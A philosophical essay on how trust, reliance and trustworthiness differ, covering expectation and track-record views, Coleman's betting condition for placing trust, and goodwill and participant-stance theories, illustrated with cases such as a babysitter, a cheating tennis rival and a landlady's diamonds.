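# Trust, trustworthiness and the evidence of past behaviour

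## What trust, reliance and trustworthiness mean

Trust is an attitude people have towards those they depend on, such as friends, doctors, plumbers and banks. It lets them act on advice they cannot check and leave valuable things in others' care, but it exposes them to loss if the other party fails. Trustworthiness is whatever makes someone or something worthy of that attitude. The truster is the one who trusts, and the trustee is the person or thing trusted. Philosophers have written a great deal about trust and trustworthiness, mostly about relations between people. Carolyn McLeod reports in *Trust*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that they have settled rather little.

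Two short, natural definitions might settle the disagreement. On the expectation view, to trust something is to believe that it will behave as expected. Something is trustworthy, on the track-record view, if past events give good reason for that belief. For example, a friend who has repaid every loan is trustworthy with money because her repayments give a lender good reason to believe that she will repay the next one. A lender who believes this trusts her.

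The definitions are appealing because they fit together and use only the ideas of belief and evidence. They treat trust as a belief and trustworthiness as what makes that belief reasonable. They also require no insight into motives. In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Schneier (2025) uses "social trust" for the kind that people extend to strangers, whose motives they do not know but whose behaviour they find reliable and predictable. For example, a passenger boards a bus knowing nothing about the driver's character. Because the definitions do not refer to motives, they also apply to things that have none, such as bridges, clocks and software.

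Archivists and engineers use closely related concepts. In archival work, Duranti's 2013 account, which appears in the glossary of InterPARES Trust, a project on trust in records, counts a custodian's reputation among the traditional grounds for trusting the records in their care, and reputation comes from an evaluation of past conduct. In engineering, the closest concept appears in "Trustworthy AI", a chapter of *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity* (edited by Braunschweig and Ghallab, 2021). Raja Chatila adopts software engineering's notion of dependability, the delivery of a service that users can justifiably trust. Stuart Russell, in the same chapter, holds that we trust a machine if and only if we have good reason to believe that it will act in ways beneficial to us.

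Russell's formula resembles the pair, but it ties trust to benefit, whereas the expectation view mentions only expected behaviour, and it leaves open where the good reason comes from. Michael Fisher, who wrote the chapter's pages on verification, looks for that reason in mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. Such a proof covers situations that have never arisen, so it does not depend on the system's past behaviour. Russell's "if and only if" is also odd, because people often trust without good reason. A definition that rules this out confuses the attitude of trust with the grounds for it, which is an easy mistake to make when discussing trust.

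### The attitude, the property and the evidence

Suppose a couple leave their four-year-old with a babysitter, Nina, and go out to dinner. Someone who says there is "a lot of trust" in this arrangement could mean any of three things. The first is the couple's attitude towards Nina, which shows in their enjoyment of the meal. The second is a property Nina has or lacks, that of being a babysitter who would get up when the child cries and know what to do if he choked. The third is any evidence that connects the two, such as a neighbour's recommendation or earlier evenings that went well.

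Ideally, trust, trustworthiness and evidence of trustworthiness occur together, but any of them can occur alone. For example, a couple might hand over their child to Nina, a careless babysitter, without asking her any questions when she arrives cheerful and on time. They trust her, but she isn't trustworthy, and they have no good evidence that she is.

Now suppose Nina has just moved to town. She is patient, knows first aid and would wake at the first cough, so she is trustworthy. But nobody in town has ever seen her at work, so the couple hire someone else.

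Evidence of trustworthiness can exist without either trust or trustworthiness. Suppose Nina has looked after the neighbour's daughter on ten evenings and nothing has ever gone wrong. That is decent evidence that she is a good babysitter, but here it is misleading. The girl slept through all ten evenings, and so did Nina, with headphones on, which the neighbour doesn't know. The couple hear about the ten evenings but are still too nervous to leave Nina in charge, so they stay at home.

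McLeod follows ordinary usage in treating trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. The track-record view is harder to classify. If "past events" means the events that people know about, then Nina the newcomer is not trustworthy until somebody has watched her, and Nina with the headphones is trustworthy. Both verdicts look wrong. A defender can reply that "past events" means everything that has happened, known or not, which includes the episode with the headphones and whatever past the newcomer presumably has. That reply gets the verdicts right, but the couple may then have no way to discover the good reason, and much of the definition's appeal was the idea that a truster could judge trustworthiness by looking at the record.

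### Trusting someone to do something

Russell Hardin describes trust as generally a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X, and McLeod adopts this formula. "The couple trust Nina" usually means that they trust her to do something in particular. In this case they trust her to look after a child for an evening, and the question of whether they trust her to do their tax return has never come up. Annette Baier, whose work from the 1980s shaped much of the later debate, wrote of trusting someone with a valued item, and others make the third part a whole domain of activity.

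The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* credits H. J. N. Horsburgh with first distinguishing, in 1960, this three-place trust from two-place trust, in which A simply trusts B. Most philosophers treat the three-place form as basic and explain the two-place form in terms of it. Katherine Hawley holds that trusting someone in the two-place way means relying on her to fulfil whatever commitments she may have. Paul Faulkner objects that an infant trusts its mother without having any task in mind. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton add that hardly anyone would analyse love or friendship by starting from a three-place relation, and that trust may be like them. Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, distinguishes three-place trust from both two-place trust and trustworthiness, and confines his theory to the three-place form.

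We can leave open which form is basic, because the expectation view and the track-record view both need the three-place form. "Behave as expected" means little until we specify X, the thing the person is expected to do, and a track record is always a record of doing something in particular. If someone has looked after a sleeping child well on ten evenings, that is evidence about the eleventh evening, but much weaker evidence about a day at the beach.

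According to McLeod, the couple can trust Nina with the evening only if they are vulnerable to her and rely on her to be both competent and willing.

Vulnerability means at least that Nina could let them down and that they accept this. If they spent dinner watching her on a camera feed, ready to run home, they would risk less, and it would be odd to say that they trusted her. Other precautions are compatible with trust. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a parent who buys extra insurance before lending the car to a teenager can still trust the teenager. It is hard to say exactly when precautions become incompatible with trust.

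Competence and willingness can fail separately. One babysitter may be eager but not know what to do when a child chokes, while another is a trained nurse who is unwilling to make the effort. Their evenings may end the same way, so a record of outcomes alone would not distinguish them. The difference still matters for predicting how the next evening will go, since a first-aid course would help only the eager babysitter. Theories of trustworthiness disagree about whether willingness must also come from the right motive, such as goodwill.

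### Reliance

These conditions seem hard to reconcile. If the couple rely on Nina to stay awake, surely they believe that she will. But if they believe that, in what sense do they regard themselves as vulnerable?

Holton's 1994 account of reliance removes the puzzle. On his account, to rely on something happening is to plan on it: "I need to work around the supposition that it will." This doesn't require certainty. The couple book a table for eight o'clock and order a taxi for half past seven. These plans depend on Nina arriving on time, so the couple are relying on it, even if she was late last time and they would put her chances of being punctual at four in five.

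In this sense, we can rely on things as well as people. We rely on chairs to hold us and on the weather not to turn suddenly cold. Many philosophers deny that anyone trusts a chair, and the common view is that trust is reliance plus some extra factor. Philosophers disagree about what this factor is, though many connect it with the way trust, unlike mere reliance, leaves us open to betrayal.

Reliance also differs from the belief involved in the expectation view, because someone can have either without the other. The couple rely on their taxi at half past seven without such a belief, and if they never went out, they could be sure that Nina is splendid without relying on her.

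*Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* also raises a difficulty for *reliance plus something*, which is that reliance responds to practical reasons but trust does not. Suppose the dinner is the couple's one chance to meet an important client, and Nina is the only babysitter free that night. This gives them a good reason to rely on her but no reason to trust her. It also gives them no reason to believe that she will stay awake, since the importance of the dinner is not evidence that she will. In this respect, at least, trust is more like belief than like reliance, which counts in favour of the expectation view.

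### Justified and well-grounded trust

People who ask whether they were right to trust somebody may be asking whether their trust was, in McLeod's terms, justified or well-grounded. Trust is justified when it is rational for the truster, for instance because good evidence supports it, and well-grounded when the trustee is in fact trustworthy.

The neighbour who has come home to ten quiet evenings trusts Nina completely. Her trust is justified, because her evidence supports it, but it is not well-grounded, because Nina was asleep. The couple who hand over their child because of a smile are lucky if the babysitter turns out to be excellent. Their trust is then well-grounded but unjustified.

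McLeod writes that justified trust minimises the danger of trusting and that well-grounded trust eliminates it. The second claim seems too strong. Well-grounded trust protects parents against a babysitter's carelessness and indifference, but hardly against accidents, since even a competent and willing babysitter can slip on the stairs.

The distinction creates a problem for the track-record view. Having good reason from past events is a sensible condition for *justified* trust, but as a definition of trustworthiness it cannot account for the neighbour's case. Past events gave her good reason to trust Nina, yet she trusted the wrong person. If such reason were all it took to make Nina trustworthy, the neighbour could not have trusted the wrong person. The defender can avoid this problem only by counting events that the neighbour could not have known about, as already mentioned.

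### Two senses of "expect"

The expectation view has its own difficulty, because "expected" can mean two things. In *Trust within Reason* (1998), the philosopher Martin Hollis contrasted two kinds of expectation, which Pelligra explains with everyday cases in *Trusting in reason. Martin Hollis and the roots of plural rationality*. We expect the sun to rise, an old alarm clock to ring, and a person of fixed habits to do the usual thing. These are predictive expectations, or beliefs about what will happen, and we are surprised when one fails.

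Someone who lends a book or leaves a child with a teacher has a different kind of expectation. The lender predicts that the book will come back, and also expects the borrower to recognise an obligation to return it. This second expectation is normative, meaning that it is a demand about what someone ought to do. If the teacher wanders off and leaves the child alone, blame is appropriate as well as surprise. McLeod reports Margaret Urban Walker's view that we hold people responsible when we expect them to act as they should, and not only as we assume they will.

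What we predict people will do usually matches what we demand of them, which is why the word "expect" can serve for both. But the two can differ. A father may tell his daughter that he expects her home by ten, yet predict that she will come in at eleven. Or take an amateur tennis player whose rival calls the lines on his own side of the net. He has cheated in every match they have played, so she expects him to cheat today. When he calls one of her good shots out, he does what she predicted but not what she has a right to demand.

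On the predictive reading, he behaved as expected, and the two definitions give a bizarre result. She believes that he will behave as expected, so she trusts him. His unbroken record of cheating gives her excellent reason to believe it, so he is trustworthy. Nobody talks like this except ironically ("trust him to call that one out"). The three-place form helps a little, since one can say that she trusts him to cheat but not to play fair. But even "trusts him to cheat" sounds wrong when meant seriously. If Baier is right that trust involves relying on the other person's goodwill, it is wrong, because a person who depends on someone to act selfishly, and fully expects it, is still not trusting them.

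On the normative reading, to trust someone is to believe that they will do what they ought to do. This reading correctly classes the rival as untrustworthy, but a list of past matches is no longer enough to establish that. The list shows how often he called good balls out, but those calls count as cheating only under the rules of tennis. The definition may also no longer cover everything it did before. Alarm clocks and bridges have no obligations, so only the predictive reading seems to have the wide scope that made the pair of definitions attractive.

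## Trust as an expectation about behaviour

The example of the tennis player and her cheating rival is a problem for the predictive reading of the expectation view, but many social scientists have adopted versions of that reading that are more careful than the bare formula. The best known comes from the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who in 1988 defined trust as "a particular level of the subjective probability" with which one agent judges that another will perform some action. A subjective probability is a person's degree of confidence that something will happen, from 0 (certain that it won't) to 1 (certain that it will). According to a contributor to MeatballWiki, a wiki about online communities, many papers on systems analysis simply repeat Gambetta's definition.

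Gambetta required that the truster form her estimate before she can monitor the action, or regardless of whether she ever could, and that the action affect what she herself does. So a couple who watch Nina on a camera feed do not trust her to stay awake, however certain they are that she will. A newspaper reader who thinks a foreign minister will probably resign does not trust him to resign, because nothing the reader does depends on it.

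Gambetta's definition of a trustworthy person also gives the right verdict on the tennis case, and it does so without mentioning obligations. Banu reports in *Whom Do We Trust?* that Gambetta took a trustworthy person to be one who performs an action "beneficial or at least not detrimental to us". The rival's bad line calls harm the player, so her confidence that he will make them does not amount to thinking him trustworthy.

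The economist Partha Dasgupta gave a similar account in the same year. He wrote that trust matters "before one can monitor the actions of" others, as quoted by McLeod in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. According to Banu, Dasgupta called people trustworthy when they fulfil their part of an agreement. An agreement fixes what the trustee is supposed to do, whatever the truster predicts, so a player who agrees to the rules and then breaks them is untrustworthy by this standard too.

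The management scholars Das and Teng came closest to the wording of the expectation view. In a 2004 passage that appears in the InterPARES Trust glossary, they describe subjective trust as an assessment of the probability that a person "will perform as expected". "Expected" cannot mean "predicted" here, because a lender who gives a friend a 30 per cent chance of repaying predicts a default, and a friend who defaults would then have performed as expected. Elsewhere, Das and Teng write of the probability of a *desirable* action. On this reading, "expected" refers to what the truster wants, rather than what the truster predicts or the trustee owes, and trust is confidence that the trustee will do it. This is the most defensible form of the expectation view.

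### Adding vulnerability

Gambetta's definition covers what the truster thinks but not what she is prepared to do. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who study organisations, included both in their 1995 definition. *Normal acts of irrational trust* (Weber, Malhotra and Murnighan, 2005) quotes their definition of trust as "the willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness must rest on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not she can monitor or control them. In 1998, after reviewing work from several disciplines, Rousseau and colleagues similarly defined trust as a psychological state that includes an intention to accept vulnerability because of positive expectations.

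A person can trust someone under one kind of definition but not the other. Suppose a homeowner is 97 per cent sure that a builder will finish the job, but refuses on principle to pay anybody a deposit. He may well trust the builder by Gambetta's definition, but he does not by Mayer and colleagues' definition. His neighbour thinks the builder is probably a crook, but pays him a deposit because her roof is leaking and nobody else will come. She does not trust him by either definition, because her willingness to be vulnerable does not rest on a favourable expectation.

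Computing has one definition of trust based on expectation and another based on vulnerability. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium that writes specifications for security hardware, defines trust as an expectation that a device will behave in a particular way for a specific purpose. In its scheme, a chip records a cryptographic fingerprint of each program as the computer starts up. An outside party can then request the fingerprints and compare them with those of approved software. A match is good evidence of what the computer is running, and so of how it will behave, but it is no evidence that the behaviour will suit the owner. For example, a computer can behave exactly as expected and always refuse to copy a film its owner has paid for.

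In security engineering, a trusted component is one that could violate the system's security guarantees, as one reader explains in a comment on John Wentworth's *On Trust* (2023), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong. If an engineer calls Alice trusted to guard the cookie jar, this means only that she could leave it unguarded. The term would apply even if she were known to steal cookies. In his textbook *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson contrasts this with a trustworthy component, which is one that won't fail. Engineers therefore prefer a system with few trusted components, and they want those few to be trustworthy.

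"Trusted" in this sense describes Alice's position, not anyone's opinion of her. The usage separates how much harm Alice could do from how likely she is to do it, though it sounds perverse to outsiders. People usually conflate the two when they talk about trust.

### When trust pays

In 1990 the sociologist James Coleman combined the two questions in a rule for when a rational person should place trust. He treated placing trust as a bet. The trustee behaves well with probability p, in which case the truster gains G. If he doesn't, she loses L. If she declines to trust him, she neither gains nor loses.

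Her expected gain from trusting is pG and her expected loss is (1 − p)L. Trust pays when the gain is larger:

pG > (1 − p)L

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)G gives Coleman's condition:

p/(1 − p) > L/G

The left side is the odds that the trustee will behave well, and the right side is the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. Solving for p gives p > L/(G + L), which is easier to use.

Suppose a supplier offers a shopkeeper some stock but wants payment in advance. If the goods arrive, she will make a profit of 100. If they don't, she will lose the 900 she paid. L/G is 9, so paying is worthwhile only if the odds of delivery are better than nine to one, which means that p must exceed 0.9. At exactly 0.9 she breaks even on average, since her expected gain and expected loss are both 90. At 0.85 her expected gain is 85 and her expected loss is 135, so it would be foolish to pay even though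 she is quite confident that the goods will arrive.

In 1962, the psychologist Morton Deutsch had already defined a choice as trusting only if the possible harm is greater than the possible benefit. L/G is then greater than 1, so under Coleman's condition a sensible truster always needs better than even odds.

Now suppose that the shopkeeper puts her supplier at 0.95, and that he offers her three different orders.

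| Order | Gain if he delivers | Loss if he doesn't | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 100 | 25 | 0.20 |
| Standard | 100 | 900 | 0.90 |
| Large | 200 | 9,800 | 0.98 |

The shopkeeper should accept the sample and the standard order and refuse the large one, on which she would lose 300 on average. *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter of an online book about trust and computing, distinguishes how much trust someone has in a situation from how much the situation requires. Her trust in the supplier is 0.95 in every case, but she needs 0.90 for one order and 0.98 for another.

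Refusing to trust someone is therefore not necessarily a criticism of them. In a 2013 passage that appears in the InterPARES Trust glossary, the American standards agency NIST warns that organisations buying computing services from outside may find it impossible to place significant trust in a provider. It attributes this to the level of risk in the service, not to any untrustworthiness in the provider. Its suggested remedies include encrypting the data and buying insurance, both of which reduce L. If the shopkeeper pays 20 for a policy that refunds 700 of her 900, her gain falls to 80 and her loss to 220, so p need only exceed about 0.73. She can then sensibly pay a supplier whom she could not sensibly have paid before, even though he is no more trustworthy.

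Coleman's condition assumes that the alternative to trusting is worth nothing, which is often false. If an established wholesaler would give the shopkeeper a guaranteed profit of 50, the expected profit from trusting the supplier has to exceed 50, and the threshold for the standard order rises from 0.90 to 0.95.

Suppose she can also pay 30 to send someone to his warehouse and find out for certain whether he can deliver. At p = 0.95, her expected loss from paying him without checking is 45, so the visit is worth the money. Skipping the visit becomes cheaper only when p rises above about 0.967. Between 0.90 and 0.967, then, paying without checking is better than walking away but worse than checking first.

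*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) treats trust as reduced monitoring, meaning that a player who trusts another checks less often what the other did. It uses repeated games, in which the same players meet many times and can follow strategies such as cooperating only if the other player cooperated last time. Such strategies require each player to know what the other did. Theorists have traditionally assumed that a player who observes an action can tell instantly, and at no cost, whether it was cooperative. If checking costs something, a player with good reason to check less often saves money by trusting.

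People do not follow Coleman's condition very closely. Psychologists study this with the trust game, in which one player chooses between a safe outcome and handing control to a second player. Handing over control increases the total available, but the second player can either share it or leave the first player worse off than before. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* reports experiments in which changes in the possible outcomes affected trust more than comparable changes in the chance that the second player would share. People therefore trusted too much when that chance was low and too little when it was high. The condition can still serve as advice, but someone's willingness to take the risk does not reveal their estimate of p, which is a problem for researchers who use the game to measure what people expect of each other.

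### Belief or decision

For Gambetta, trust is an estimate. Coleman's condition is about placing trust, which is something a person does. Which of them is describing trust?

According to Banu, Russell Hardin holds that trust is a belief about someone's trustworthiness, not a decision or an action. If he is right, some ordinary remarks make no sense. Wentworth objects to "I decided to trust her" because, he argues, beliefs should follow from what one already thought and the evidence one has since received. If there still seems to be room for a choice, something has probably gone wrong. "Trust me" has a similar problem, because a request is not usually a reason to change one's mind about the facts.

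Wentworth prefers to ask what led somebody to make a claim rather than decide whether to believe them. If Alice repeats a news report that a drug prevents cancer, he ignores her. If she is the sort of friend who checks the methods and statistics in medical papers, he takes the claim seriously.

Wentworth guesses that when people talk of deciding to trust, they may mean an unspoken contract, in which one person agrees to believe Alice and Alice accepts that she will suffer in some way if her claim turns out false. The threat gives her a reason to be careful, so the decision to trust her makes her claim more likely to be true. Similarly, a supplier who would otherwise deliver 85 per cent of the time might deliver 95 per cent of the time to a shopkeeper who made it plain that she was counting on him, and she could then reasonably decide to trust him. But Wentworth thinks that such cases are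 rare. He discounts much of what his mother repeats from the news because he thinks she can't reliably tell what is true, and a contract wouldn't change that.

Several readers replied to *On Trust* with a simpler argument, that you can decide to rely on somebody while still in doubt. Suppose you are 95 per cent sure that someone is on your side. You can choose a plan that benefits you if they are and hurts you if they aren't, or you can choose a safer one. You have a real choice between the plans, and your estimate is 95 per cent whichever you choose. Another reader gives the example of a rope bridge. After estimating its strength as well as you can, you still have to decide whether to cross.

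This reply seems right as far as it goes, and it fits Holton's account of reliance, which does not require certainty. *Can We See It?*, from the same book as the chapter on calculations, uses a threshold to combine the estimate and the decision. Trust is a matter of degree while we are working out whether to trust someone, but it is all or nothing once we decide, because the shopkeeper either sends the money or keeps it.

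But the decision to rely cannot be all there is to trust either. Suppose, in the sample order, that the shopkeeper thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance of delivery. That is above the threshold of 0.20, so she should send the 25. She sends it, expecting to lose it. She has decided to rely on the supplier, at least in the sense of betting on him, but hardly anyone would say that she trusts him. Deutsch's definition excludes this case because she stands to gain more than she could lose, and Mayer and colleagues' definition excludes it because she does not expect the supplier to deliver.

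Perhaps "trust" refers to more than one thing. Das and Teng distinguish subjective trust, which is the estimate, from behavioural trust, which is the action that results from it. The essay *Trust and partnership* calls it unfortunate that English has one word for both the confidence a person has earned by past behaviour and the act of putting faith in them well beyond what they have earned. According to the essay, people who say "just trust me" usually want the second.

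The second kind is hard to defend on Coleman's terms. If the evidence supports 0.85 and the matter requires 0.90, faith that makes up the difference is a bad bet. The best defence comes from another reply to *On Trust*, according to which a person who says "trust me on this" risks some of their credibility, because the listener will take them less seriously in future if the advice turns out badly. People do not usually take that risk over things they doubt, so the request may itself be some evidence that they are right. If so, the listener can properly raise their estimate without going beyond the evidence.

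### The objection that this is only reliance

The philosopher Karen Jones calls theories of this kind "risk-assessment views". As McLeod explains them, they hold that we trust people whenever we rely on them because we think the risk of doing so is low, and that people are trustworthy if they are willing, for whatever reason, to do what we trust them to do. Jones objects that these views do not distinguish trust from mere reliance.

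Suppose a landlady keeps diamonds in an unlocked drawer. Her lodger is a thief, but he is convinced that the diamonds are glass. She knows both facts and puts the chance that he will leave the diamonds alone at 99 per cent, so she leaves the drawer unlocked when she goes away for the weekend. She has made her estimate without monitoring him, it affects what she does, and the conduct she predicts would benefit her. She is also willing to be vulnerable because of what she expects. All the definitions so far imply that she trusts the lodger with her diamonds, but she plainly doesn't.

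Nickel and Vaesen (2012), in *Risk and Trust*, describe trust in Hobbes's political philosophy as rational confidence that others will cooperate in return, with a powerful authority to enforce their promises. Hobbes calls this confidence trust even if citizens keep their word only because they fear punishment.

A modern defender can argue similarly that someone making a plan needs to know whether the other party will perform, and that the threshold is the same whatever produces the performance. Social scientists who want to explain why people trade with strangers may not need more than this either. Dasgupta's *Trust as a Commodity*, for example, treats reputation as a capital asset in which both honest and dishonest traders invest. Both may behave honestly as a result, although their motives differ. A theory that had to sort the traders by motive before it could explain the trading would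 be harder to use and might explain no more.

Banu agrees that separating trust from reliance "adds little to our understanding of trust in real life", because trust means little unless we act on it, and to act on it is to rely. You would doubt a friend who claimed to trust you but never relied on you for anything. But she rejects the risk-assessment view. She thinks that trust, unlike mere reliance, includes a belief that the other person is trustworthy, and the landlady has no such belief about her lodger. For Banu, a trustworthy person must be responsive to the truster as well as competent and predictable.

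Nickel and Vaesen also describe a conception of trust as an alternative to calculating risks. In a passage quoted in the InterPARES Trust glossary, they note that people may willingly rely on others out of habit, or for social or moral reasons. A woman who leaves her house keys with her sister may never have considered the chance of a burglary. A defender of the view that trust is an expectation can reply that she has an estimate she never worked out, and that we could discover it by seeing what risks she would take. But the trust-game experiments are evidence that people's willingness to take a risk is a poor guide to the probability they assign.

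The defence from planning is stronger, though it works best for a single decision in settled conditions. Dasgupta's dishonest trader behaves well while his reputation is worth more to him than anything he could steal. If he is about to retire, a customer who knows only that he has always delivered will set p too high. The landlady would likewise be unwise to leave the drawer open after a jeweller moved in downstairs. When planning further ahead, even someone who cares only about estimating p correctly has to ask why the trustee behaves well.

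If the lodger took the diamonds, the landlady would be upset and would reproach herself for leaving the drawer unlocked, but if her sister took them, she would feel betrayed. She might have put the chance of either theft at one in a hundred, so the difference between her reactions cannot come from the probability she assigned.

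## What trust adds to expectation

Immanuel Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his daily walk. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier thinks that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed their trust.

Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his daily walk, satisfy the more careful definitions of trust as an expectation. They are almost certain that he will appear, they have years of evidence for it, and they act on the prediction before they can check it. A neighbour who misses a coach because of him also learns that she was vulnerable to him. But she has no grounds for reproaching him, because he never agreed to help anyone tell the time.

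Nguyen gives a similar case in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*. A lecturer notices that a colleague walks past his door at five to twelve every day, and he starts to treat this as his signal to leave for class. If she doesn't pass one day, he may be disappointed but can't reasonably criticise her. If she had promised to knock on his door and then didn't, he would feel betrayed, even though he might have been equally confident of her in both cases.

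Reliance can also outlast trust. Baier imagines a local shop where somebody has poisoned some of the food. People with nowhere else to shop still buy food there. They may rely on new security guards to deter poisoners, but they no longer trust their fellow shoppers.

Cases like these are the main support for the common view that trust is reliance plus a further factor. The lecturer relies on his colleague in both versions, so reliance alone can't explain why feeling betrayed is appropriate in only one of them. To find the further factor, philosophers have asked what would make that feeling appropriate.

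### Disappointed, let down and betrayed

Baier wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that later philosophers neglected the second half of the phrase. A goalkeeper who trusts a defender to cover the near post feels let down if the defender doesn't, but it would be melodramatic to feel betrayed. The same goes for a journal editor whose author misses an agreed deadline. But if the author finishes the paper and sends it to a rival journal, the editor may well feel betrayed. According to the essay, this is because some joint projects depend on loyalty, and only a breach of loyalty is a betrayal.

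This seems right, and it makes the further factor easier to find, because a theory of trust does not have to count every missed deadline as a betrayal. It still has to explain why the editor can hold the author to account for the missing paper when Kant's neighbours could not hold him to account for his lie-in.

A trustee can also betray someone while doing exactly what that person expected. In *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, Hinchman describes a person who does what another trusts her to do, but only because someone has coerced her. Suppose a man trusts his brother to visit their mother in hospital. The brother goes, but only because an aunt has threatened to cut him out of her will. The man's prediction was correct, but he could still feel betrayed when he learns about the threat.

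Conversely, people can betray someone who expected it, as Judas betrayed Jesus. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* explains this case by distinguishing trusting behaviour from the attitude of trust. On this account, by keeping Judas among the apostles, Jesus was trusting him to stay loyal, even though he expected him not to. Whether or not that explanation is right, people can evidently feel betrayed by something they predicted.

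### Goodwill

Baier proposes that to trust people is to depend on their goodwill towards us. If we depend only on their habits, their fears or motives that have nothing to do with us, we merely rely on them. A comedian depends on an audience's reactions and a blackmailer on a victim's fear, but neither is trusting anyone. The proposal also correctly implies that the landlady was not trusting her lodger, a thief, when she left her diamonds in an unlocked drawer because he believed they were glass. She was depending on his mistake. If she had left the diamonds with her sister, she would have been depending on her sister's goodwill.

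But we can apparently trust people without supposing that they have any goodwill towards us. In an example from Onora O'Neill, a patient trusts a doctor to exercise proper professional judgement, even though he knows the doctor finds him irritating. Holton points out that soldiers who raise a white flag trust the enemy not to shoot them, though the two armies wish each other harm.

In 1996 Karen Jones defended a theory like Baier's, but interpreted goodwill broadly enough to include conscientiousness, so that the irritated doctor has goodwill too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones later worried that this made goodwill a "meaningless catchall" for any positive motive, whether or not it was directed at the truster, and she gave up the theory.

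Holton also argued that depending on goodwill is not enough for trust. His example is a confidence trickster. Suppose he tells a stranger at a railway station that somebody has stolen his wallet, and asks her for the fare home. He depends on her goodwill, since the trick works only on kind people, but he doesn't trust her. If she walks away, he will try somebody else, and it would be ridiculous for him to feel betrayed.

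Zac Cogley replies that trust includes a belief that the other person *owes* us goodwill. The trickster has no such belief about the stranger, so he doesn't trust her. This is a good reply, but it means that goodwill alone no longer distinguishes trust from reliance, because the distinction now depends mostly on what the trustee owes.

In one of Baier's own examples, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better purple and paints it while the parents are out. Baier says that he has acted in an untrustworthy way, however great his goodwill. The parents left him in charge of the child, not the decoration, and a trustworthy babysitter would have understood that.

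### The participant stance

Holton looked for the further factor in the truster's attitude instead of the trustee's motives. He argued that when we trust people to do something, we rely on them from the "participant stance", treating them as people rather than machines and being ready to feel grateful if they do it and betrayed if they don't. He took the idea from P. F. Strawson's work on resentment and similar reactions. Holton's account handles both of the cases that are difficult for the goodwill view, since the soldiers with the white flag are ready to feel betrayed and the trickster is not.

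*Trust and trustworthiness* (Wright, 2010) defends Holton's proposal and goes further, arguing that trust requires no expectation at all. Soldiers who surrender to an army whose culture they know little about can't predict what it will do, but Wright thinks they can still trust it not to shoot. The case is hard to judge, because the soldiers may only be hoping that it won't.

Wright also claims that people who merely expect something feel no gratification when it happens, whereas people who trust do. This is doubtful. A man who has trusted his wife to collect the children from school every weekday for six years probably feels nothing in particular when they all come home. Gratitude is more typical of trust that is new or obviously risky.

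Katherine Hawley raised a more serious problem. In one of her examples, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a colleague misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch to work, and Hawley relies on eating the leftovers. She presumably regards the colleague as a person and is grateful for the food, but she would have no grounds for feeling betrayed if one day there was none left. Hawley made a similar point against Holton, arguing that a partner can rely on her to cook dinner, and thank her for it, without this being a matter of trust.

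Holton could reply that the participant stance must include a readiness to feel betrayed over this particular thing, and that someone who eats leftovers has no such readiness. This gives the right verdict, but it doesn't explain why feeling betrayed would be unreasonable over leftovers and reasonable over a broken promise. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* likewise objects that theories of this kind leave betrayal itself unexplained. A readiness to feel betrayed may be a reliable sign of trust, but it doesn't explain what trust is.

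### What the trustee ought to do

Perhaps we feel betrayed when people fail to do what they should. Margaret Urban Walker connected trust with normative expectations, or demands. Kant's neighbours could predict his walk, but their expectation was not normative because they had no right to demand it.

However, a demand alone is not trust. The tennis player whose rival always cheats demands honest line calls from him as firmly as she would from anybody, but she doesn't trust him. Paul Faulkner's version of the idea, which he calls affective trust, avoids this problem. The truster relies on someone, thinks that they ought to prove dependable, and expects them to do so *for that reason*. The tennis player has no such expectation of her rival. The man whose brother visited the hospital did have that expectation, but it was false because his brother went for the sake of the will.

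Faulkner also recognises predictive trust, which is relying on someone and believing that they will do what we rely on them to do. He regards it as a genuine kind of trust, though one that can be disappointed but not betrayed. Predictive trust is very nearly what the expectation view describes, so on Faulkner's account that view is correct about one kind of trust but leaves out the kind that can be betrayed.

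But some trust that people feel strongly about seems to involve no demand. Simpson, in *Trust: A Philosophical Study* (2023), mentions a two-year-old looking forward to the breakfast her father will make. She trusts him because she knows he loves her, and she may not have the concept of what he ought to do. Simpson also reports an example from Matthew Bennett, in which two friends change and drift apart, and the trust between them dissolves although neither has wronged the other. If their trust had basically been a set of demands, we would expect its end to involve one of them failing to meet those demands.

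Baier thought any adequate theory of trust should cover the trust children place in their carers. A defender of a theory that leaves this out could say that a small child has only a primitive forerunner of trust, but it would be strange to exclude the people who depend on others most.

### Being counted on

A person can have goodwill towards someone and still object to being trusted by them. Suppose a man tells his neighbour that he is counting on her to drive him to the airport at five in the morning. She likes him and wishes him well, but she resents being expected to drive him. Jones had already added a condition to her early theory to deal with such cases. The truster must also expect the other person to be favourably moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. In her later work, this idea replaced goodwill altogether. She wrote in 2012 that trustworthy people take the fact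 that others are counting on them as a reason to come through.

Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit also connect trust with this kind of responsiveness. They point out that we can openly declare trust. A woman can tell her sister, "I'm counting on you to look after my diamonds", and saying so may make the sister more careful. The landlady could hardly tell her lodger that she was counting on him to keep believing her diamonds were glass. The same test excludes the trickster at the station, but it doesn't exclude threats, which also work in the open, so a theory of this kind also needs some restriction on how the trustee responds.

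For example, a gangster's accountant may know that his boss is counting on him and treat this as an excellent reason to get the books right, since people who fail the boss tend to be killed. The boss is relying on the accountant's fear. Jones's early wording helps here, because the accountant is not *favourably* moved by his boss's dependence and would much rather the boss depended on someone else.

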